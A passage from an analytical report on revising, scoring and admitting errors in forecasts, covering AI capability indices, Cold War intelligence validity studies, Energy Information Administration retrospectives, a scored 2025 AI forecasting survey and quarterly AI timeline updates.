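| Old method | 2045 | 2041 |
| New method | 2038 | 2036 |

The headline forecast moves from 2045 to 2036. Changing the evidence first attributes four years of that shift to evidence (2045 to 2041) and five to method (2041 to 2036). Changing the method first attributes seven years to method (2045 to 2038) and only two to evidence (2038 to 2036). Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the new method makes less difference to the 2026 answers than to the 2024 ones.

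Averaging the two orders gives three years for evidence and six for method. That is a reasonable convention, but it hides the disagreement between the orders. A publisher who wants to look steady could also choose whichever order gives the smaller change of belief. Printing all four dates avoids both problems and takes little space. If the question has been reworded, the publisher doesn't have the lower left figure and can only estimate it, as under the two assumptions about the 2024 edition. When evidence, method, respondents and wording all change together, there are 24 orders and 16 combinations, and nobody can calculate most of the combinations, so publishers do well to change one thing at a time.

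### One scale from many tests

An index built from many tests can go on after any single test has worn out. Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α, the slope, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of results.

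For example, take an old test with difficulty 130 and a new one with difficulty 150, both with a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Capability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 50% | 12% |
| B | 145 | 82% | 38% |
| C | 160 | 95% | 73% |

Between B and C, the score on the old test rises by 13 percentage points and the score on the new one by 35, but both imply the same 15-point gain in capability. C doesn't need a score on the old test, because B's scores on both tests establish the distance between the tests.

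That distance depends on the results used to estimate it. If B's developer had trained it on similar problems and it scored 50 percent on the new test, B's result alone would put the new test's difficulty at 145. C, which took only the new test, would then be rated 155 instead of 160, although C itself had not changed. With many models taking many tests, such errors tend to cancel out. *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page, describes a case where they might not. Anthropic runs its own version of the index with mostly internal benchmarks, and its results are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the two sets.

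Epoch reports scores for 264 models on 59 benchmarks, up from nearly 40 benchmarks at launch. It keeps saturated tests in the calculation because they still help score older models. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores further from these two values tend to be more uncertain. The 90 percent interval is 149 to 152 for GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5; 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026; and 86 to 103 for the small LLaMA-7B of early 2023.

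Epoch warns in its FAQ that, because it estimates everything together, a model's score can shift when new results arrive for other models, and that it may revisit the two fixed points. A 2025 forecast that a model would reach 160 by a certain date could therefore be right on one edition of the index and wrong on the next. A forecast question should name the edition that will settle it, or state the target relative to a particular model.

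Critics also doubt that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch holds that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so none can show whether progress is speeding up. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks in METR's data that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

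The two measures agree on the recent pace. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, matching METR's 131 days. METR's results are among the 59 inputs to the index, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the scale to detect sudden accelerations. Lewis's objection applies to that use, because a bend in the line could come from the scale, but it does not affect the ranking of models.

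### When to retire a question

A test can be retired when it no longer separates the models people want to compare. Epoch admits a model to its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, and the same band is a sensible guide for dropping a test from the headline. Epoch rates the puzzle test ARC-AGI at difficulty 145 with a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 160 would score about 96 percent and one at 170 about 99 percent, a small difference for ten points of progress.

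A successor test has to be ready well before the current one saturates, because two tests can only be joined where both still produce informative scores. METR admitted in its progress report that the version 1.1 suite was nearly saturated about a month after its release. A publisher on that schedule needs to start work on each replacement when it releases the current version.

Some measures fail because the people being measured change their behaviour. METR ran a randomised trial of how AI affects software developers' speed and found that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the results understated the speedup. Repeating the same design would have kept the series comparable in form while the bias grew. METR called the method unreliable and began to change it.

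A survey's publisher can ask respondents whether today's best system already meets a question's definition. If people who know the same facts disagree widely, their answers mostly reflect how they read the definition. A large revision, or a forecast that now looks foolish, is a bad reason to retire a question, because retiring it removes the record that readers need.

When a question changes, one edition should include both the old and new wordings and report the number of answers to each. Where the data allow, it should also report results for the four combinations of old or new method with old or new evidence. The old series should stay available under its own name. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a concise model for the notice of a change. It gives the date, a link to the old version, and the numbers of problems corrected (123 in the first three tiers and 12 in the fourth)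 and removed (5 in the first three tiers and 7 in the fourth).

When a publisher retires a forecast question, it should commit in the retirement notice to recording the outcome. If a survey asked for years about an event in 2040 and then dropped the question, the old answers will still turn out right or wrong in 2040. If the outcome goes unrecorded, the publisher could make the series look more accurate by dropping questions whose forecasts seemed likely to be wrong.

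## How publishers check and admit past errors

Publishers can handle an error in an earlier edition in several ways, some much more informative to readers than others. One is to silently replace the old figure with the new one. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq did this when it changed 100 tonnes of chemical agent from a maximum to a minimum, and only someone who had kept the previous year's figures could have noticed. Readers of a correction notice learn that a particular statement was wrong, but not how many others were.

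A postmortem examines how the forecasters worked, usually after a conspicuous failure, and can explain that failure. But people rarely investigate forecasts that came true, so they may blame a method that also produced most of the successes. In a scored retrospective, the publisher compares all its old forecasts with the outcomes, as far as they are known. This shows readers how often the forecasts were wrong, by how much and in which direction, but not why.

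### Corrections that came late or stopped short

Before the 2003 invasion, nearly all US intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi émigré, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service handled him and would not let the CIA question him. The presidential commission's *Case Study* describes how his story was discredited in stages.

| Date | Event |
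|---|---|
| Summer 2003 | Analysts in Iraq begin to doubt that two captured trailers were laboratories. The people Curveball had named as colleagues deny knowing of the project. |
| September 2003 | Former supervisors say that his office fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret work began. |
| End of October 2003 | The investigating analysts report that his information was "all false". |
| January 2004 | Travel records show that he was abroad when he claimed to be working on the project. |
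| 4 February 2004 | Staff brief George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence. |
| March 2004 | CIA officers question Curveball, who cannot explain a wall that would have blocked the trailers' route. The CIA and the Defense Department then recall all his reports. |

About five months passed between the investigators' conclusion and the recall. The CIA's Inspector General gave three reasons for the delay. Senior managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its search first, the agency was still trying to get access to Curveball, and the managers responsible for biological weapons could not settle a dispute among their own analysts. Analysts also told the commission that their managers worried about how a reversal would look to the agency's leaders and to officials in Washington.

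Some of this caution was reasonable. Managers feared disowning Curveball and then finding that his story held up, much as hurricane forecasters fear shifting a storm's forecast track and then having to shift it back. But the managers could have marked the reports as doubtful in October, without declaring them false, and decided later whether to withdraw them.

A warning about a source may not help if the old reports stay in circulation. In May 2002 the Defense Department's human intelligence service concluded that another source on the mobile laboratories was a fabricator. It issued a notice about the source but did not recall the reports. Analysts began using the reports again within months, and they appeared in the October 2002 estimate and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council.

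The Forecasting Research Institute made a much smaller mistake in the first report on its expert panel, and corrected it faster. The institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The panellists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and a pseudonymous contributor, titotal, worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

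Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. They expect 85 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and, because people will disagree about what counts, 20 percent to choose it if it does not. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the panellist's best answer is the average of the two possibilities:

0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20 = 35 percent.

A panellist who answered 23 percent and had the same opinion of the panel would give rapid progress less than a 5 percent chance.

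By early December 2025, a few weeks after publication, the institute had changed the wording in the report and its announcement so that the 23 percent now refers to the share of panellists. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this, as well as the institute's reason for asking the question indirectly, which is that votes can be counted but a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored objectively.

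The new wording describes the question accurately, but the answers are still ambiguous. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted giving a probability instead of a share of the panel. Nobody knows how many others did the same. titotal suggested asking panellists directly for the probability and adding a separate question that the institute could score.

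### The validity studies

The US intelligence agencies once required their analysts to criticise an old estimate before replacing it. From the early 1950s, officers had written postmortems that listed the gaps in the information behind each estimate. By the end of 1954 they had written well over 50, but had not tried to judge whether the estimates were right. In April 1955 the Intelligence Advisory Committee, made up of the heads of the agencies, agreed to add a second review, six months to a year after publication, to compare each estimate with later events.

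The detailed rules followed in September. Whenever the agencies revised an estimate, each had to submit a critique of the old one with its contribution to the new one. The Board of National Estimates, the senior officers in charge of drafting, combined these critiques into a "validity study". The board or any agency could also request a study at any time, so estimates that were seldom revised could be checked too. The rule was stricter than today's Directive 203, which requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from an old one but not to evaluate the old one.

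The agencies completed four studies in 1955, 26 in 1956 and 28 in 1957, then about 16 a year until 1962, for a total of roughly 150. Most were one or two pages long. The reviewers gave no percentages and seem to have had no common standard for calling a judgement valid. Their verdicts amounted to "valid", "flawed" or "too early to tell", with variations such as "partly in error".

Most verdicts were favourable, but the reviewers concentrated on the mistakes and could be blunt about them. The estimators had put the chance of a settlement in Algeria within a year at slightly better than even. In August 1957 the reviewers called this incorrect. They said the estimators had overestimated France's willingness to face reality and failed to foresee the French government's move to the right, and they also blamed the Suez crisis. Other reviewers found that estimators had overrated Juan Perón's ability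 to keep the Argentine army loyal and underestimated China's economic growth.

The Algerian verdict also shows why the lack of a standard mattered. If "slightly better than even" meant 55 percent, the estimators had also given a 45 percent chance of no settlement. One such forecast cannot be right or wrong by itself. The reviewers could have tested the odds by counting how many of the forecasts that gave them came true, but each study covered only one estimate.

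The most thorough review came in 1958, when Abbot Smith, deputy to Sherman Kent, head of the Office of National Estimates, went through more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1957. Smith found hundreds of judgements, most of them sound, and three "truly serious" errors. The estimators failed to foresee how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death, and took a long time to recognise the change properly. They gave no hint that the upheavals of late 1956 in Eastern Europe were possible. They also failed to foresee Soviet intervention in the Middle East in late 1955.

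Smith traced the most important wrong estimates to "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur" in the Soviet bloc. Reviewers of other estimates often found a similar fault, too little attention to nationalism and popular unrest. Smith nevertheless concluded that the office had no recurring tendency it could correct. This is puzzling, because a checklist or a sceptical colleague might catch a habit of expecting too little change. Smith may have meant that no rule could tell an estimator which changes to expect.

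The programme faded out around 1962, and the CIA has not declassified any memo explaining why. Kent later wrote that the office was dismayed at its "failure to do a more convincing job" of the studies and much relieved when the committee let them lapse. The agencies were also grading their own work while preparing the next edition, and they had no scale that could have shown whether they were improving. Later attempts did little better. In the 1970s officials kept a running score of political estimates for one year and found that half of the events never resolved.

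### Can anyone keep score?

Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, published in a classified journal in 1969, explained why a full accuracy score was impossible and would not be worth having. The agencies had produced 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950, containing at least 25,000 judgements. Many of these judgements could not be checked. If an estimate said that a foreign leader was in serious trouble and the leader survived, nobody could tell whether the trouble had been real. Many other judgements depended on conditions that never came about.

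Some forecasts were wrong because someone had acted on them. A validity study of Brazil found that the expected move to the left had not happened, partly because the United States had decided to provide economic aid. If a warning leads a government to prevent the event, the forecast will look false even though it was useful.

Smith's last objection was that most of the judgements were too easy. Even if 95 percent proved right, the figure would mean as little as the batting average of a professional baseball team that played against amateurs. Counting only the important judgements would solve this, but people would disagree about which ones were important. Smith wrote that readers in high office judged the whole output by two or three estimates that mattered to them.

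Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, answered these points. They calculated that four people who each checked one judgement a day could cover Smith's 25,000 over twenty years. That assumes they work weekends; at 250 days a year, the job would take five people. Analysts could also log their main judgements in a database when they publish them, with a date for checking. Managers could rate each judgement's importance at the same time, so that nobody could later dismiss a wrong one as unimportant.

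Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that some judgements can't be checked, and propose scoring those that can, just as hospitals record survival rates even though they can't easily measure kindness. They also point out that a statement too vague to check afterwards was probably not much help to a decision-maker beforehand. Agencies' forecasts can be scored even if they don't include numerical probabilities. US analysts use a seven-step scale of words, from "remote" to "almost certain", so a scorer can read "likely" as about 65 percent and check whether "likely" events happen about that often.

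They account for difficulty by comparing scores only among people who work on similar questions. The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on the question as well as the forecaster. The best possible forecast of a coin toss scores 0.25 on average. The best possible forecast of whether the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace scores about 0.07, though it takes no more skill.

The 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined the reports from March 2005 to December 2011, with two outside experts judging the outcomes.

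| | Number | Share of all judgements |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 | 100% |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | 60% |
| With a numerical probability | 1,943 | 50% |
| With a clear outcome | 1,562 | 40% |
| Scored after other exclusions | 1,514 | 39% |

Smith was therefore right that much of the material can't be scored, but a large sample remained. The analysts put 94 percent of the scored forecasts on the correct side of even odds. The forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. Events they called 90 percent likely happened almost every time. The Brier score was 0.074, and it rose only to 0.097 when Mandel and Barnes counted vaguely worded forecasts as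 50 percent.

A high score could still come from easy questions. A forecaster who always expects things to stay the same will give 95 percent to "the president will stay in office" and 5 percent to "war will break out", and will seem very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones until something changes. Smith found this fault in the Soviet estimates. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested whether easy questions explained the high scores, using a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. The key judgements, which should be the hardest and most important, scored as well as the rest. Forecasts made with near certainty, which should be the easiest, did worse at separating events that happened from those that did not.

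These results weaken Smith's objection but do not fully answer it, because anyone who expects continuity will look more accurate in a period with few upheavals. A more demanding test would separately score the questions where something did change. The follow-up study also had to exclude 1,609 forecasts, or 44 percent, from its main analysis because their wording was too imprecise.

The Canadian example has not spread far. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations still do not track their accuracy. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) write that many US officials prefer critical reviews, but argue that experts who assess themselves only through such reviews often draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

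### Retrospectives as a routine

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has done for energy what Smith thought impossible for intelligence, though it has the advantage that its forecasts are numbers. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* projects US energy production, use and prices. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2018) explains that the agency publishes a review of past projections with each full edition, which then came out every second year. For each quantity, EIA calculates the average error, ignoring its sign, and the share of projections that were too high. The first four rows below come from EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review* of 2011, and the last from its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014*.

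| Quantity | Average error | Projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 33.3% | 20.5% |
| Price of natural gas at the well, after inflation | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| Petroleum consumption | 5.2% | 63.7% |
| Net petroleum imports | 9.9% | 63.7% |
| Energy used per dollar of GDP | 10.0% | 93.3% |

The two columns measure different faults. Oil prices are hard to predict, so a large average error is no surprise. The error in energy use per dollar was much smaller, but almost every projection was too high, so successive editions underestimated how quickly the economy would become more efficient. The 93 percent figure is less serious than it looks, because editions share assumptions and a single mistaken one can produce dozens of errors. It still shows the modellers which assumption to examine.

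Forecasters can't safely correct a bias by adding the past average error to the next forecast. In the 2011 review, about three-quarters of gas price projections had been too low. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook (AEO) Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that real gas prices had generally been lower than projected, and that gas production had in some years exceeded even the scenario designed to show abundant supply. Cheap shale gas had reversed the bias, so a modeller who had raised gas price projections in 2011 to make up for past errors would have made them worse.

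The EIA also publishes each edition's error for each year, so readers can see how its forecasts of a single year changed over time. The errors below are for US electricity generated from natural gas in 2021 and come from EIA data from 2022. The last two columns are calculated from those errors.

| Edition | Error in the projection for 2021 | Projection, with the outcome as 100 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
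| 2015 | −29.1% | 71 | – |
| 2016 | −26.1% | 74 | +3 |
| 2017 | −23.7% | 76 | +2 |
| 2018 | −12.4% | 88 | +11 |
| 2019 | −0.7% | 99 | +12 |
| 2020 | +4.0% | 104 | +5 |
| 2021 | −9.3% | 91 | −13 |
| 2022 | −0.7% | 99 | +9 |

Five upward revisions in a row look like slow updating, but these projections assume existing laws, and this is only one quantity. Readers could test for slow updating more fully by repeating the exercise for every quantity and year in the EIA's tables and running Nordhaus's regression on the results, though few publishers provide the data needed to do this.

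After its forecasts badly underestimated the rise in inflation that peaked at 11 percent in 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In his April 2024 report, Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks, which suggested that the shocks of the period were more to blame than faults peculiar to the Bank. He was more critical of the Bank's forecasting systems, especially its out-of-date software. He recommended that staff routinely identify large forecast errors and their causes, and that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and drop the "fan charts" it used to show uncertainty. The Bank promised to act on all 12 recommendations, and by late 2024 it was describing three cases for how quickly inflationary pressure would fade.

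Bernanke's comparison with other central banks gave readers a benchmark, which the EIA's tables lack. Readers cannot tell whether an average error of 33 percent for oil prices is poor or excellent without knowing how well other forecasters, or a simple rule such as "no change", would have done.

### Scoring a year of AI forecasts

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 drew just over 400 forecasters, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. After the year ended, Epoch AI and the survey's organisers compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

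| Question | Figure given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
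| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts are less impressive than they look, because many participants had more information than the second column shows. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent and the best SWE-bench score from 55 to 72 percent. By the AI Futures Project's count, 275 of 413 participants answered after the announcement. The organisers ranked early and late forecasters separately as well as together, but the median in the table combines them.

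Epoch AI added a correction under the results in its post, noting that the OSWorld outcome has changed from 66.3 to 72.6 percent since publication. The change raised the forecasters' error from about 6 points to about 13, but the post still describes this forecast as "fairly close", which was written for the old figure.

Forecasters missed revenue by the widest margin, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40 percent of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters had written that they expected it to double or triple.

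The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were.

| Risk | Median probability of a higher rating | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Raised | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Raised | 0.49 |
| Models acting autonomously | 65% | Raised | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | None, as OpenAI dropped the category | – |

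The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Epoch AI rightly describes the results for cybersecurity and autonomy as correct calls, but the low forecast for weapons outweighed them. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give real help to non-experts who wanted to make such weapons. Three questions are too few to say much about skill.

The organisers had an interest in the result, since several of them have published short timelines. Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he judged the outcomes and chose the scoring method. Three colleagues came 10th, 16th and 41st, but only those who agreed to be named are listed, so these ranks may overstate how well the team did. The AI Futures Project notes that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that the forecasters' median date of 2030 for human-level AI is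 on track. Its results give little support to that inference, because participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner.

### How forecasters defend a failed forecast

Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts and recorded what they said when they were wrong. They defended their failed forecasts in a handful of recurring ways. Any of these defences may be true in a particular case, so a publisher needs a way to check them.

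| Defence | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions I assumed did not hold | The IEA on solar power and new policies | Rerun the model with the real conditions |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | Suez, in the review of the Algerian estimate | See whether the forecaster had allowed for shocks of that size |
| It very nearly happened | A coup that failed by an hour | Ask the same about forecasts that only just came true |
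| I was only wrong about the timing | Soviet jet bombers, forecast for 1952, arrived in 1954 | Set a date in advance and count late and early arrivals |
| The opposite mistake would have been worse | Overcounting enemy missiles | State before the outcome which error costs more |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | A 10 percent event occurs | Score many forecasts together |

The table leaves out a broader defence, that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast. Experts who use this defence should also expect no credit for their correct forecasts. Tetlock found that experts who had been right seldom asked whether they had just been lucky.

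In a 1969 article, Smith answered one by one a list of intelligence failures that Senator Thomas Dodd had just given the Senate. Smith conceded some of them, admitting that the agencies had overestimated Soviet missiles around 1961 and later underestimated them. On the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, Smith replied that analysts had called them possible, though not likely. But a few pages earlier, Smith had argued that "possible" expresses no judgement of probability, and that a forecaster deserves little credit for using it.

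Smith then proposed a fairer test, and concluded that the estimators had given advance notice of every important new Soviet weapon in the past fifteen or twenty years. The test counts only weapons that appeared, so an estimator who predicted every conceivable weapon would pass. One of Smith's successes, the heavy bomber, began with the sighting of a single aircraft of a type that nobody saw again.

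Critics can be as selective as forecasters. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong", in which politicians blame an agency for missing a threat, then for raising a false alarm. The agency may respond to each scandal by shifting towards the opposite error, as US analysts did on Iraq after underestimating its nuclear programme in 1990. Changing the alarm threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Tetlock and Mellers want politicians of both parties to agree on measures of accuracy beforehand, so that neither side can pick examples that suit it afterwards.

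Publishers who avoid admitting errors often do so because they expect to lose their readers' trust. Experiments suggest that the loss of trust depends on what kind of failure people think occurred. The management researcher Peter Kim and three colleagues showed volunteers a recorded interview in which a job applicant was accused of filing a wrong tax return for a client. An apology won back more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was deliberate cheating. In an experiment by the psychologist Friederike Hendriks and two colleagues, readers thought a science blogger less expert once they knew of a flaw in the blogger's post, but more honest if the blogger had pointed it out than if another scientist had.

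Most forecasting errors look more like ignorance than cheating, although a forecast can fail even when the forecaster is competent and honest. A publisher that reports its own errors will therefore probably lose less trust than one whose critics find them. Admitting error is riskier for an agency that people already suspect of slanting its figures for political reasons, because readers may take the admission as proof. In that case, a scored record that began before the dispute would be a better defence than an apology.

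## How often and how far to revise when AI moves fast

A publisher that scores its old editions honestly still has to decide how often to issue new ones and how far each may move from the last. The best evidence on how to update comes from the geopolitical forecasting tournament, where the most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and in small steps. AI forecasters have good reason to update often too, but small steps suit AI forecasting poorly.

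### What the tournament showed

The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 under a research programme of the US intelligence agencies. Atanasov and colleagues measured each participant's habits in three ways. Frequency is the number of different forecasts a person entered per question, magnitude is the average size of the change from one to the next, and confirmation is the share of entries that repeated the previous forecast. Someone who enters 25 percent, then 25 again, then 45 and finally 9 has a frequency of three, a magnitude of 28 points and a confirmation share of one quarter.

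The main sample was 515 people who had changed their forecasts on at least ten questions. They averaged two forecasts per question and changed them by about 20 points at a time. Participants with superforecaster status averaged five forecasts and changed them by 11 points. The researchers measured habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on one question could not create a link between the two. The table gives average Brier scores, halved from the study's 0-to-2 scale so that a 50 percent answer to a yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

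| | Updated rarely | Updated often |
|---|---|---|
| Large steps | 0.216 | 0.187 |
| Small steps | 0.197 | 0.146 |

Small revisions were mainly a sign of a better first forecast. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than anyone else but became more accurate than the others as the question went on. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links, so their advantage probably came from taking in more information.

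About half of the participants, chosen at random, took an hour of training each season. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several sources and update on news, but it did not advise small revisions. Trained forecasters were 8 to 10 percent more accurate, and their revisions were 12 percent smaller. They also updated about 15 percent more often, though chance could explain that difference. The researchers estimated that smaller revisions accounted for 29 percent of the gain in accuracy, with a range of 9 to 55 percent. Even that may overstate their effect, because training that improves the first forecast also leaves less to correct.

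The researchers then recalculated every forecaster's record with each change up to 30 percent larger or smaller, and scored the final forecast. Smaller changes worsened the scores by up to 4 percent, while changes 20 to 30 percent larger improved them by 0.3 percent. About 65 percent of forecasters would have scored better with larger changes and 25 percent with smaller ones. The effects are slight because a typical person changed a forecast only once, by about 20 points, so a 30 percent cut moved the final figure by 6 points. Still, they are evidence against any rule requiring forecasters to keep their changes small.

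### From 81 days to several decades

Half of the tournament's questions lasted no more than 81 days, and participants saw their scores during the season. A respondent who says that machines will do every task by 2047 may never get a score. The survey's date for that milestone also moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 editions, so the early forecasts needed more than small corrections.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to subjects where large shifts are common, such as sports matches or drug trials, where one event can greatly change the odds. They doubt that sudden change alone would overturn the results, because their questions covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and the pattern held for questions where the status quo changed. In AI, benchmark scores rise fairly steadily, but a single report from inside a laboratory can lead a careful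 forecaster to move a predicted date by more than a year.

The study also suggests using people's updating habits to identify skilled forecasters on subjects whose outcomes are far off, such as disruptive technologies. This would appeal to anyone running a survey on AI, because nobody can yet score the long-range answers. But giving more weight to people who make small revisions could reward the respondents who lag most, since a panellist who ignores AI news will also make small revisions. The confirmation measure would catch someone who re-enters the same date each time, but not someone who moves it a few months earlier out of politeness. Scores on short-range questions are a safer basis for weights.

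The benefit of frequent updating should transfer better to AI, because it comes from absorbing news, and there is a lot of news about AI. But the evidence for it is also limited. It mostly compares people who forecast once with people who forecast a few times, and among superforecasters, who already revised often, frequency no longer made a significant difference.

The tournament also doesn't show how often to revise a forecast of a distant event. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question, and the questions lasted between three and four months on average. Five forecasts spread over the wait until 2050 would mean one edition every five years, which is too slow for a subject where opinion about timing has moved by more than a decade in one year. The right interval depends much more on how fast beliefs are changing than on how far away the event is.

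### How much lag a shorter interval removes

If a forecaster's belief moves by g in every edition, and each published forecast gives the last edition a weight of λ and the current belief a weight of 1−λ, the published forecast eventually lags the belief by [λ/(1−λ)]·g. When λ is 0.5, the lag equals g, the movement between editions. The table applies this to a belief that moves four years earlier in each calendar year, such as an expected date of 2045 at the start of one year that becomes 2041 at the start of the next.

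| Time between editions | Movement of belief between editions (years) | Lag on publication day (years) | Lag just before the next edition (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Six months | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Three months | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One month | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The last column adds the lag that builds up while readers wait for the next edition. Even a forecaster who publishes their full belief once a year goes from no lag at publication to four years of lag twelve months later, an average of two years. The quarterly forecaster in the table holds back half of every change but averages a lag of only a year and a half. When a subject moves this fast, a quarterly series that holds back part of each change can serve readers better than an annual one that reports the full belief.

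All of this assumes that λ stays the same when the interval shortens, and it may not. Suppose the forecaster closes half of the gap per calendar year however many editions appear. The weight on the last edition must then be about 0.84 per quarter, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. The lag on publication day becomes 0.84/0.16, or about 5.3 years, and it averages 5.8 years over the quarter. The annual series averages 6, so publishing four times as often would reduce the average lag by only about 0.2 years.

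How λ changes with more frequent publication depends on why the forecaster smooths. A forecaster who smooths for lack of time has less time per edition when there are four a year, so λ is likely to rise. Li's model of advisers supports the same conclusion, since an adviser who expects another chance to correct an old position has less reason to abandon it now. A forecaster who mainly fears large jumps may behave differently, because four one-year changes are less conspicuous than one four-year change. No study has measured λ for the same forecasters at two publication intervals.

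### A series that aims at four editions a year

The clearest attempt at rapid revision comes from the AI Futures Project, the small group that includes Lifland and colleagues. It published a forecasting model in December 2025, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) set out a tentative plan for quarterly editions. The main milestone was the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In about three months, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both shifts were about a year and a half in one quarter, faster than the pace in the table.

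The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. While the group was writing it, co-author Kokotajlo's median date for that takeoff moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario kept the earlier year because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely date, and because it "would be annoying to change". A detailed story takes far more work to revise than a number, which is a reason to keep the two separate.

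The next edition came out on 16 August, more than four months after the April one, because other publications had taken priority. The dates had moved only slightly earlier, but the method had changed a good deal. The group had previously used METR's time horizon to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three gave similar dates.

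The uplift method shows how much a frequent series can depend on one uncertain input. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, so the wait is

D × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)],

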